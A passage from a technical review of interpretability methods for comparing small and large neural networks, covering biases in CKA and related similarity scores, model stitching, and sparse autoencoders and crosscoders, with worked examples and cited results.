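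Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024-by-1,024 table with others with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people viewing the same pictures. With magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was as high after shuffling the pictures as before. With brain scans (fMRI), it was only slightly higher for the correct order. Debiased CKA was zero for both sets of shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data. A researcher using only ordinary CKA would have seen a match between the networks and the brain that had little to do with the pictures.

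In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely, so either works for a single pair of layers chosen in advance. But debiasing doesn't correct for a search over layers. On the 204 pairs of image and language models, debiased CKA still correlated with ability at 0.65, and calibration reduced the correlation to −0.01. The search over layers is a plausible reason for the difference, though nobody has measured how much it contributes.

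Even debiased CKA isn't strictly unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. They study a related quantity that does have one. Write ⟨X, Y⟩ for CKA's numerator after dividing each table of similarities by the number of neurons. The centred kernel distance, CKD, is then

CKD² = ⟨X, X⟩ + ⟨Y, Y⟩ − 2⟨X, Y⟩,

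which is zero when the two models have the same table of similarities between inputs.

Their analysis treats the neurons, as well as the inputs, as a random sample. A wide layer is then a larger sample from the same population of possible neurons, which is a reasonable picture of a rescaled mechanism. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

CKD² · ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/dx + 1/dy.

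For widths of 512 and 4,096 and 1,000 inputs, ε is about 0.0032. Using 10,000 inputs would reduce it only to 0.0023, because most of the remainder comes from the small model's 512 neurons, and on this view collecting more text does not reduce that part.

The view less clearly fits a trained transformer, because researchers can record all of its neurons, and training adjusts those neurons together, so they aren't independent draws. Unlike CKA, CKD also depends on the overall size of the activations. Without normalisation, a large model whose activations were all twice as big as the small one's would show a distance from it, which would be a false alarm. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is better in general, but they argue that a zero point found by resampling doesn't correct the bias from a limited sample of inputs or neurons. Their own method needs something similar at the other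 end of the scale, where they recommend a different approach, such as a permutation test, to decide whether CKD is exactly zero.

### Tests against known answers

Correcting for chance makes a score comparable across sizes, but the score may still not respond to differences that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether scores do so in two ways in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), using BERT models with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

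The first test was for specificity, which here means that unimportant differences don't affect the measure. It compared models that differed only in their seed and checked whether a layer was closer to its counterpart in the other model than to distant layers in its own. PWCCA failed because it put layer 7 further from its counterpart than from any other layer of its own model. That result is a false alarm if nothing important differs between seeds. CKA put layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes did the same only for layers at least four or five away.

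To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and recorded when the score first exceeded the difference between seeds. They also trained a classifier on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. With the last layer intact, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Score | Components deleted before the score registered a change | Classifier's accuracy by then |
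|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. This is expected from the earlier example with 1% of the variance, because CKA weights components by the square of their variance.

Ding and colleagues then checked whether the scores track differences in behaviour. They took the hundred BERT copies from McCoy and colleagues and measured each copy's distance from the one that did best on a category of HANS sentences. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. The activations came from ordinary sentences, so the scores partly detected a difference that was barely visible in the copies' answers to those sentences. The correlation for PWCCA also suggests that its sensitivity to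 seeds isn't all noise.

The scores did much worse on a hundred smaller BERT models that differed in the seeds of both pretraining and fine-tuning. On a test of numerical reasoning, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12. This may be partly because accuracies varied less on this test than on HANS, but a researcher relying on any of these scores would have missed the differences.

Procrustes was the most consistent of the three across all the tests, which is a good reason to report it next to CKA, after calibration. However, the tests checked the scores against known accuracies, not known mechanisms, so the state-tracking models from Li and colleagues would make a stricter test.

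Han and colleagues came closer to this in 2023. They generated artificial brain data from known models and tested whether linear CKA could identify which model had produced the data. According to Murphy and colleagues, linear CKA did reasonably well, but only under unrealistically ideal conditions. Choosing the right model from a set of candidates is also easier than deciding whether two models of different sizes share a mechanism.

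### Two older results in this light

Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2019 that wider image networks learn more similar representations, and that early layers stop gaining similarity at smaller widths than later ones. Ordinary CKA scores would rise somewhat with width even if the networks learned nothing in common. For two unrelated layers of equal width d, the formula above reduces to d/(n + d). With n = 10,000 images, this is 0.006 at a width of 64 and 0.29 at a width of 4,096.

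A real rise in similarity is also plausible. If wide networks are rescaled versions of narrow ones, they approximate the same quantities more precisely, so they should resemble one another more. The artefact and the rescaled mechanism would both produce this trend, so the original result can't distinguish them, but repeating the experiment with debiased CKA could. An updated version of the paper describes that correction. The other main finding, that CKA can match corresponding layers in networks of different widths, is more reliable because it depends on which layer scores highest, and an increase shared by all the layers wouldn't change that.

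Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained image networks of many widths and depths and calculated CKA between all pairs of layers within each one. In the larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost identical representations, which looked even more like a change of mechanism with size. This pattern, which they called block structure, appeared as a bright square when the scores were plotted. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images, so it depended on size relative to the amount of training data.

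The width confound is unlikely to have caused the block, since Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator for the terms in CKA. They traced the block to a single principal component that explained most of the variance and passed from layer to layer almost unchanged. When they removed that component, the block nearly disappeared.

Layers outside the block were similar across seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Comparing a small network with a large one would therefore give low scores in those layers, which a researcher might report as a changed mechanism. Two large networks that differed only in their seed would also get low scores there, so the low scores aren't evidence that scale caused the difference.

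The component may not matter much to the computation. Nguyen and colleagues deleted parts of the network's middle stage, where the block lay, with little effect on accuracy. A few inputs can also create such a component. If 5 inputs out of 1,000 have activations 100 times as large as the rest, they contribute about 98% of the total squared activation, and CKA then depends mostly on those five. Before treating a low CKA as a sign of a changed mechanism, a researcher should recalculate it without the inputs that have the largest activations, and again without the first principal component. If the score between the small and large models then rises to the level of the seed baseline, the original difference was a false alarm.

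## Model stitching, and similar representations that serve different functions

Even a perfectly calibrated similarity score does not measure how later layers turn a layer's activations into an answer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that networks of a simple kind can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representations. Model stitching is meant to address this by running one model's later layers on the other model's activations.

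### How representation and function come apart

The network that Braun and colleagues analyse has one hidden layer and no ReLU. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations h, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output y:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h.

Now insert any invertible matrix Q after W₁ and its inverse before W₂:

h = QW₁x, y = W₂Q⁻¹h.

Q⁻¹ cancels Q, so the output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activations change. As an example, let W₁ and W₂ both leave their input as it is, and let

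Q = [1 3; 0 1], Q⁻¹ = [1 −3; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The original network represents the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. The new network represents them as (1, 0) and (3, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Its second layer then turns (3, 1) back into (0, 1). With the negatives of both inputs added to the sample, linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.71, while the average CCA correlation is 1. As with uneven duplication, treating the lower CKA as a sign of change would be a false alarm.

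In the reverse case, the two networks share W₁ but have different W₂, so their hidden layers match perfectly while their outputs differ. Comparing the outputs would reveal this difference, but not in every case. Suppose the hidden layer holds one number for an object's colour and another for its shape, each either 1 or −1, and the two numbers are equal in every test image. One network outputs the colour number and the other outputs the shape number. Their representations and outputs agree on the whole test, so every similarity score is perfect, yet they use different information. Only an image in which the two numbers differ would distinguish the networks. Similarity scores therefore miss this change, even when corrected for width or depth.

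Braun and colleagues show that a network's hidden layer can vary greatly without changing the output. For example, they could arrange the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. They call a representation task-specific if the training data alone determine the table of similarities between inputs, and task-agnostic if that table depends on which of the many possible sets of weights the network has.

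### Noise in the parameters restores the link

Trained networks often do have similar representations, so something must discourage elephants. Braun and colleagues looked for a practical advantage of task-specific representations. Accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs turned out not to require them, but robustness to noise in the parameters did. If small random errors disturb both matrices, the expected loss grows with

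‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X holds all the inputs. The activations multiply any error in W₂, and the weights in W₂ multiply any error in W₁, so large values in either place make the network fragile. For the four inputs in the example, this sum is 6 in the original network and 33 after inserting Q.

All networks that minimise the sum have the same table of similarities between inputs. This table doesn't depend on the width of the hidden layer, so a small and a large network of this kind, trained on the same data, would have a CKA of 1 as long as neither is too narrow for the task.

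Training methods that keep parameters small may push real networks in this direction, though Braun and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Minimising the total size of the weights, without regard to the activations, also gives a unique table, but generally a different one. Two networks with the same function could therefore match imperfectly because their training settings differ, which is another reason to compare models trained the same way.

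Simulations with ReLU networks gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They then rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's predicted class for any training image. In other tests they altered networks in ways that preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating neurons or adding neurons with no outgoing connections. Parameter noise raised the error faster in the altered networks than in the originals. The difference was smallest for duplication, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

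These constructions are artificial, so they don't provide an estimate of how much ordinarily trained networks differ. But they show that a high similarity score doesn't establish that two networks share a function, nor a low score that their functions differ, without further evidence about how the networks were trained.

### Correlated stimuli

Neuroscientists face the problem of colour and shape when they use RSA to compare image classifiers with the visual cortex. Many treat a network with a high RSA score as a good model of vision, even though such networks fail to account for the results of most psychological experiments on vision. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to argue that systems that classify objects in different ways can easily get high scores. If the features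 that two systems use are correlated across the images, the same pairs of images will have similar representations in both systems. RSA compares only these similarities between images, so it gives a high score even when the features are different.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using regression to remove the part of each model's similarity table that is predictable from the similarity of the raw inputs. In its tests, this correction helped distinguish networks with related functions from random ones. But two identical tables remain identical after the same subtraction, so the correction can't distinguish the colour network from the shape network. Dujmovic and colleagues instead recommend experiments that manipulate the images. For language models, that would mean writing sentences in which two candidate cues point to different answers.

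### The stitching procedure

Stitching adds the later layers to the comparison. For models A and B, the steps are:

1. Cut each model after a chosen layer and freeze all its parameters.
2. Fit a map from A's activations at its cut to B's activations at its cut.
3. Run inputs through the front of A, then the map, then the back of B.
4. Divide the accuracy of this combination by B's own accuracy.

A is the sender and B is the receiver. The map is usually affine, which means that it multiplies the activations a by a matrix M and adds a fixed list of numbers c:

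T(a) = Ma + c.

A more flexible map could learn to do the task itself, and its success would then reveal little about A.

M can be rectangular, so stitching is still defined when the two models have different widths. A map from Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B takes 512 numbers to 4,096, so M has about 2.1 million entries, and the same M is applied to every token. The mapped activations lie within a 512-dimensional slice of the large model's space. A map from the large model to the small one discards at least 3,584 dimensions.

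If a wide layer consists of several copies of each neuron in a narrow one, stitching works perfectly in both directions. The narrow-to-wide map copies the activations, and the wide-to-narrow map averages the copies. This holds even if some neurons are copied more often than others, whereas such uneven duplication lowers CKA and can cause a false alarm about a change of mechanism.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers of different shapes. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that stitching between networks with different seeds works better as the networks get wider. They widened the sender and receiver together, so their result gives a baseline at each width for networks that differ only in seed, but doesn't test a narrow network against a wide one.

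### Two ways to train the map

Task loss matching adjusts the map until the stitched model gives the right answers, or the same answers as B. Direct matching uses ordinary least squares to make the mapped activations as close as possible to the ones B produces for the same input, without using the answers.

In tests by Csiszárik and colleagues, task loss matching reached nearly B's full accuracy at most layers of a standard image network, whereas accuracy under direct matching collapsed at several layers. However, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that task loss matching's high scores are misleading.

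They trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers to classify images. They checked whether each method could match a layer to itself, and to its counterpart in a network with another seed. The table shows how often the right layer had the highest score.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other seed, ResNet | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
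| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by activation error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity initialized the map with the direct-matching solution, which doesn't have this problem, so training the map must have caused it.

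Their explanation is that B's later layers respond to every possible list of activations, including lists that B's earlier layers never produce. Suppose B's layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is always zero in normal operation, and the later layers calculate the score for "cat" as h₁ + 5h₂. Normally only h₁ affects the score. A map trained on the task can send A's evidence for cats into h₂ and get a high score, although B never represents cats that way. The stitched model is then accurate even though the two representations don't resemble each other.

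To check for this, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually separate the activations produced by task loss matching from B's own, in many cases perfectly. They could do so even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training started from the identity map. But when direct matching achieved high accuracy, the mapped activations looked normal. Csiszárik and colleagues also found that a receiving network can stay accurate when its input activations change. When they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy, CKA fell below 0.7 with little change in accuracy.

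Direct matching is therefore the safer choice, but the vision transformer results in the last column are discouraging for work on language models, which are also transformers. The vision transformer has 12 layers, so guessing would pick the right one 8% of the time, and direct matching judged by accuracy picked it only 12% of the time. This may be partly because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so several layers are almost equally good matches. Direct matching can also be too strict, because it gives the same weight to errors in directions that B's later layers use and errors in directions they don't.

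### Successful stitches between networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks trained to use known cues. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST images so that each digit had its own colour, then trained ResNet-18 networks on variants of this set. One network had to name the digit when the colours were random, and another had to name the colour and ignore the digit. Both classify the original coloured images with over 98% accuracy, the first by shape and the second by colour.

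Smith and colleagues then used task loss matching to stitch the colour network into the digit network at five depths. At every depth, the stitched network was more accurate on the original coloured images than the digit network alone, so by the usual standard the two networks are fully compatible.

The colour network might have passed on shape information that its task did not require. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a sender trained on plain patches of colour and a receiver trained on grey digits, then trained and tested the map between them on plain colour patches, which contain no digits. The stitched model still reached 100% accuracy at every depth, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own task. They also replaced the sender with random noise, drawing ten random lists of activations, one per class, and adding a little noise to each to make thousands of samples. These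 also stitched perfectly into the digit network.

The effect extends beyond digits. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 76% accuracy alone. Stitching clustered noise into its later layers gave 97% to 100% accuracy, though stitching into the first two positions failed, with accuracy under 5%. In another test, a sender trained on ImageNet was stitched into the last layer of a receiver that identifies bird songs. The stitched network sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, while the receiver achieved 78% on bird songs.

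Smith and colleagues suggest that the stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random clusters. Their explanation is geometrically plausible, because an affine map can send ten clusters in general position to any ten places if the sender's layer has at least nine dimensions. The map only has to send each cluster to a place that the receiver already assigns to the right class. At the earlier layers, the maps in these experiments had less freedom because they had to treat every position in an image alike, but they evidently had enough.

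In some of these experiments, the map learned a task that the receiver had never seen, which goes beyond normal practice. The original colour and digit pair doesn't have this weakness, because both networks solve the same task. Their mechanisms differ by design, and stitching did not detect the difference.

### A stitch that takes account of what each model ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept this criticism and say the problem arises because ordinary stitching does not test whether the two models ignore the same differences between inputs. For example, a network that relies on colour gives nearly the same activations to a red 3 and a red 8, but a network that relies on shape does not.

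Their version makes this check part of training the map. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the cut nearly match those for the real image. The result can look meaningless to a human, and a receiver that relies on other cues will respond to it differently than to the real image. They fit the map to the receiver's responses to these artificial images, then test it on real ones. If the models ignore different things, the map learns the wrong correspondence and the stitched model fails.

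The team stitched four senders into one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The senders were the network itself, a copy with another seed, a network pretrained by a different method, and one trained on photographs with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, even the pixel network matched well in the deep layers. Direct matching also wrongly showed a good match, so avoiding abnormal activations isn't enough. With the artificial images, the match with the pixel network quickly fell to chance.

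They also measured how much a map exploits cues that neither network has learned. They trained maps on images containing such a cue, pixels that revealed the class, then tested them on images with the correct pixels and on images with the pixels swapped between classes. Ordinary stitches did better with the correct pixels, so the map itself had learned the cue. The new procedure greatly reduced this gap.

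This is an improvement, but the scores also dropped between networks that differed only in their seed. A low score between a small and a large model may therefore be a false alarm, unless networks that differ only in seed score clearly higher. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity, and they tested only image classifiers. Adapting the method to text would be awkward because tokens are discrete. Researchers would have to adjust the embeddings instead, and the adjusted embeddings might not correspond to any sentence.

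### Reading a stitch between a small and a large model

With task loss matching, a success is weak evidence because it shows only that the sender's activations separate the answers well enough for an affine map to exploit, which is also true of clustered noise. A failure is stronger evidence, as Balogh and Jelasity note, because the method allows so much freedom and training still found no map that made the combination work. But training may have missed a good map, so the score is only a lower bound on what the best map could achieve.

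Stitching can also fail because one model is less capable than the other. Smith and colleagues used one network trained on ImageNet and another trained on a version of ImageNet with misleading textures. Stitching the first into the second gave 74% accuracy, above the second network's own 60%. The reverse stitch reached only 49%, well below the first network's own 76%. They attribute this mainly to the second network's poorer performance on its own task. A small language model is usually weaker than a large one, so stitching the small model into the large one may fail for the same reason.

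Stitching in both directions helps to separate these explanations. The table applies when the map is fitted by direct matching and tested on inputs not used to fit it, and when success is judged against stitches between same-size networks trained from different seeds.

| Small into large | Large into small | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | Each layer supplies what the other model's later layers need, as a rescaled mechanism would. |
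| fails | works | The large model has added a quantity or computes the old ones more precisely. |
| works | fails | The large model lacks something the small one uses, or holds it at another depth. |
| fails | fails | The mechanism has changed, the layers don't correspond, or the map is poor. |

The second row is the hardest to interpret because it could reflect either a new quantity, which would be a changed mechanism, or finer precision, which would be a rescaled one. Extra information unrelated to the task also produces a similar asymmetry. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, how well regression predicted one hidden layer from another depended more on how much irrelevant information each layer carried than on whether the networks had the same function. Judging a stitch by the receiver's accuracy instead of the error in the activations reduces this problem.

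A wide sender also gives the map more input dimensions, so some successful stitches from large to small may be due to the map alone. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this effect by stitching from a network with random parameters. If an untrained copy of Pythia-6.9B works nearly as well as the trained one, the trained model's success is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

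Even two successful stitches at one layer can miss a change that happens later. In the example of colour and shape, the networks have identical hidden layers and differ only in which number they read out afterwards, so both stitches work perfectly on any image. Each stitch joins one model's front to the other's back, so it never runs a model's own front and back together. Researchers therefore need to stitch at several depths and test on inputs where the candidate mechanisms disagree. With Qin and colleagues' networks, they would fit the map on ambiguous questions and test it on unambiguous ones. If the front comes from a network that learned the linear rule and the back from one that learned the hierarchical rule, the answers at successive depths should show where the first network's rule begins to determine the output.

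## Shared feature dictionaries for two models

Feature dictionaries are meant to list which quantities two models share and which only one of them has. A stitch doesn't provide this list, but shows whether one model's later layers can work with another model's activations. A feature found only in the large model may be a new intermediate quantity. If it is, and the model uses it for the task, the mechanism has changed.

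### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a list z with one number per feature, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets most of the numbers in z to zero. Each feature has a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, which is the pattern of activations that the feature adds when it is active. Training minimises

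‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (penalty on z),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. The L1 penalty adds up the feature activations, which pushes many of them to zero. Some autoencoders have no such penalty. TopK keeps the k largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch.

Researchers can compare two models either by training a separate autoencoder on each and matching the features afterwards, or by training one dictionary on both models at once.

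### One model, two different dictionaries

Separately trained dictionaries can differ greatly even when both autoencoders are trained on the same model, which is a serious problem for matching them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Comparing more seeds helped only a little. With nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

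The model was the same in every case, so none of these differences reflects a change of mechanism. Finding that 60% of a large model's features have no partner in a small model may likewise be a false alarm. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Smaller models tended to have more overlap, so a baseline measured on the small model would make the large one look more unusual than it is.

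In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is much higher than 42%, partly because they compared only decoder vectors and used smaller dictionaries. Most features reappeared in almost every autoencoder or in almost none.

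When the team removed features from the reconstruction and ran GPT-2 on the result, next-token prediction got far worse without the stable features than without the unstable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they are active. A comparison limited to stable features would therefore lose little of what the model does on ordinary text. It might lose more on a specialised task, because a feature that is rarely active overall can be active on most of that task's inputs.

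Instability doesn't always mean that a dictionary has missed something. Take three features with decoder vectors along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another dictionary might instead have

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These vectors are also at right angles to one another and span the same space, but no vector in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so none of the features match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that in GPT-2, the unstable features of different autoencoders spanned much the same subspaces. Comparing the spaces that groups of features span would avoid some false alarms that come from matching features one by one.

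A feature's explanation isn't enough to tell whether the feature is real. Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched features had clear explanations, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on untrained transformers also produced features with plausible explanations.

Dictionary size causes another difference, feature splitting, in which several specific features in a large dictionary replace one general feature in a small one. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and brackets. Researchers often make the dictionary a fixed multiple of the layer's width. At 32 times the width, Pythia-70M gets 16,384 features and Pythia-6.9B gets 131,072, so splitting would make the large model's features look more specific even if both models represented the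 same quantities. Equal dictionary sizes can also bias the comparison, because the large model may represent more features. A better control is to train a small and a large dictionary on each model and measure how much of the difference appears between two dictionaries for the same model.

### Matching features between model sizes

Decoder vectors from models of different widths have different numbers of dimensions, so their cosine similarity isn't defined. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features by their activity instead. They ran the same text through both models and matched each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across tokens. They then applied SVCCA and RSA to the decoder vectors, with one row per feature instead of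 one per input, to test whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. For example, features for related emotions might lie close together in both.

The model pairs they compared included Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and the 2B and 9B versions of Google's open Gemma 2. They report high similarity between middle layers, compared with a baseline of randomly paired features. However, they first removed feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs that shared no keyword among their top tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. The first of these steps raised the scores significantly. The filters make sense for testing whether matching features are arranged alike, but they also discard features without a good partner, which are the most likely signs of a changed mechanism. Two models can therefore score high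 after filtering even if many features exist in only one of them.

A trained map can also carry features from one model to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained affine maps in both directions between the residual streams of a small and a large model. They used direct matching, with a penalty that made each map nearly undo the other. The table shows the average next-token loss for each model alone and for the stitched combinations, with the increase over the receiving model's own loss in brackets.

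| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+5%) |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) | 2.81 (+1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

The last column helps to interpret the Gemma result. Activations mapped from the large model's space to the small model's and back end up in the same narrow slice of the large model's space as activations mapped from the small model. The round trip loses 13%, while starting from the small model loses 39%, so the narrow slice explains only part of the loss. The rest may come from information that Gemma 2B lacks, represents less precisely or represents in a form that an affine map can't convert. It is also unclear how much of the loss is due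 to the difference in size, because there are no stitches between same-size models trained from different seeds for comparison.

Chen and colleagues then used the maps to transfer an entire autoencoder from the small model to the large one. They mapped the large model's activations down, applied the small model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a new autoencoder for the large model. When they transferred an autoencoder from Gemma 2B to 9B, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Some of that rise is unavoidable because the 2B model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's have 3,584, so the transferred autoencoder can't describe at least 1,280 of the large model's dimensions.

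The transferred dictionary was more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from random values, even counting the computation for the maps. The transferred features also moved less during training than randomly initialised ones. This suggests that many of the small model's features have close counterparts in the large one, though a comparison with random starting values doesn't show how many.

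After mapping, simple classifiers trained on Pythia-70M's activations worked almost as well on Pythia-160M as classifiers trained directly on the larger model. Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, was less consistent. Vectors from one Gemma model were used to make the other answer in a different language, and they worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

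### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether, because it learns one dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For a small model A and a large model B, it computes a single activation for each feature j from the activations of both models,

f_j = ReLU(e_j^A · h^A + e_j^B · h^B + b_j),

where e_j^A and e_j^B are the feature's encoder vectors. It then reconstructs each model with its own decoder vectors:

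ĥ^A = Σ f_j d_j^A + b^A, ĥ^B = Σ f_j d_j^B + b^B.

The two decoder vectors can have different lengths, so the method works for models of different widths. In the L1 version, training minimises

‖h^A − ĥ^A‖² + ‖h^B − ĥ^B‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖).

If a feature is useful only for reconstructing B, its decoder vector in A should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R_j = ‖d_j^B‖ / (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖).

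A feature with a norm of 0.9 in B and 0.1 in A has R = 0.9, which suggests that it is exclusive to B. Equal norms give R = 0.5. Some researchers use another formula that gives 0.94 for norms of 0.9 and 0.1, so a cut-off for one measure can't be applied to the other.

The score depends on the overall size of each model's activations. If B's activations were nine times as large as A's, a feature that mattered equally to both could have norms of 9 in B and 1 in A, which again gives R = 0.9. Researchers therefore rescale both sets of activations to a similar size before training.

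Rescaling doesn't correct for duplication that affects some features more than others. If one neuron carries a feature in A and m identical neurons carry it in B, its decoder norms are 1 in A and √m in B. R is then 0.59 for two copies and reaches 0.8 only at sixteen copies. Ordinary duplication should therefore rarely raise a false alarm, if training finds the right decoder vectors.

### How an L1 penalty makes shared features look exclusive

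Training a crosscoder with an L1 penalty can make features look exclusive to one model when they aren't. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with the version Google trained further for conversation. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, whose decoder norm was near zero in the original model. Minder and colleagues traced many of these to two artefacts of the penalty. The two models are the same size, but neither artefact depends on that.

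They call one of the artefacts complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to model B's activations and 0.3 units to model A's, and the penalty is 0.6 for each unit the crosscoder uses to reconstruct it. In B, the crosscoder minimises

(1 − r)² + 0.6r,

where r is the amount it reconstructs, and the best value is r = 0.7. In A, it minimises (0.3 − r)² + 0.6r, and the best value is r = 0. The decoder vector in A disappears because the benefit of reconstructing such a small contribution is less than the penalty. R is then 1, although the true contributions would give 1/1.3, or 0.77. The concept is still present in A, but as part of the reconstruction error.

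The other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one feature for each model. Suppose a concept has activation 2 and decoder norm 1 in both models. A single shared feature has a penalty proportional to 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two exclusive features have penalties of 2 × 1 each, which add up to 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss is the same. If training produces the split version, the dictionary contains one feature exclusive to A and another exclusive to B for a concept that both models represent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, whose decoder vectors point in the same direction.

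To detect both artefacts, they developed a check called latent scaling. For each chat-only feature, they find the multiplier β that makes its chat decoder vector fit the original model's activations best, by minimising

Σ ‖β f_j d_j^chat − h^base‖²

over many inputs. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is absent from the original model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. To find out which artefact is responsible, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. A high ratio for the reconstruction error indicates complete shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction itself indicates latent decoupling, because other features are already describing the concept.

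Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test, so most of the differences this crosscoder reported were false positives by that standard.

BatchTopK removed most of the problem. It has no penalty on decoder norms, so small contributions aren't forced to zero. It also limits how many features can be active at once, which favors one shared feature over two separate features for the same concept. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check.

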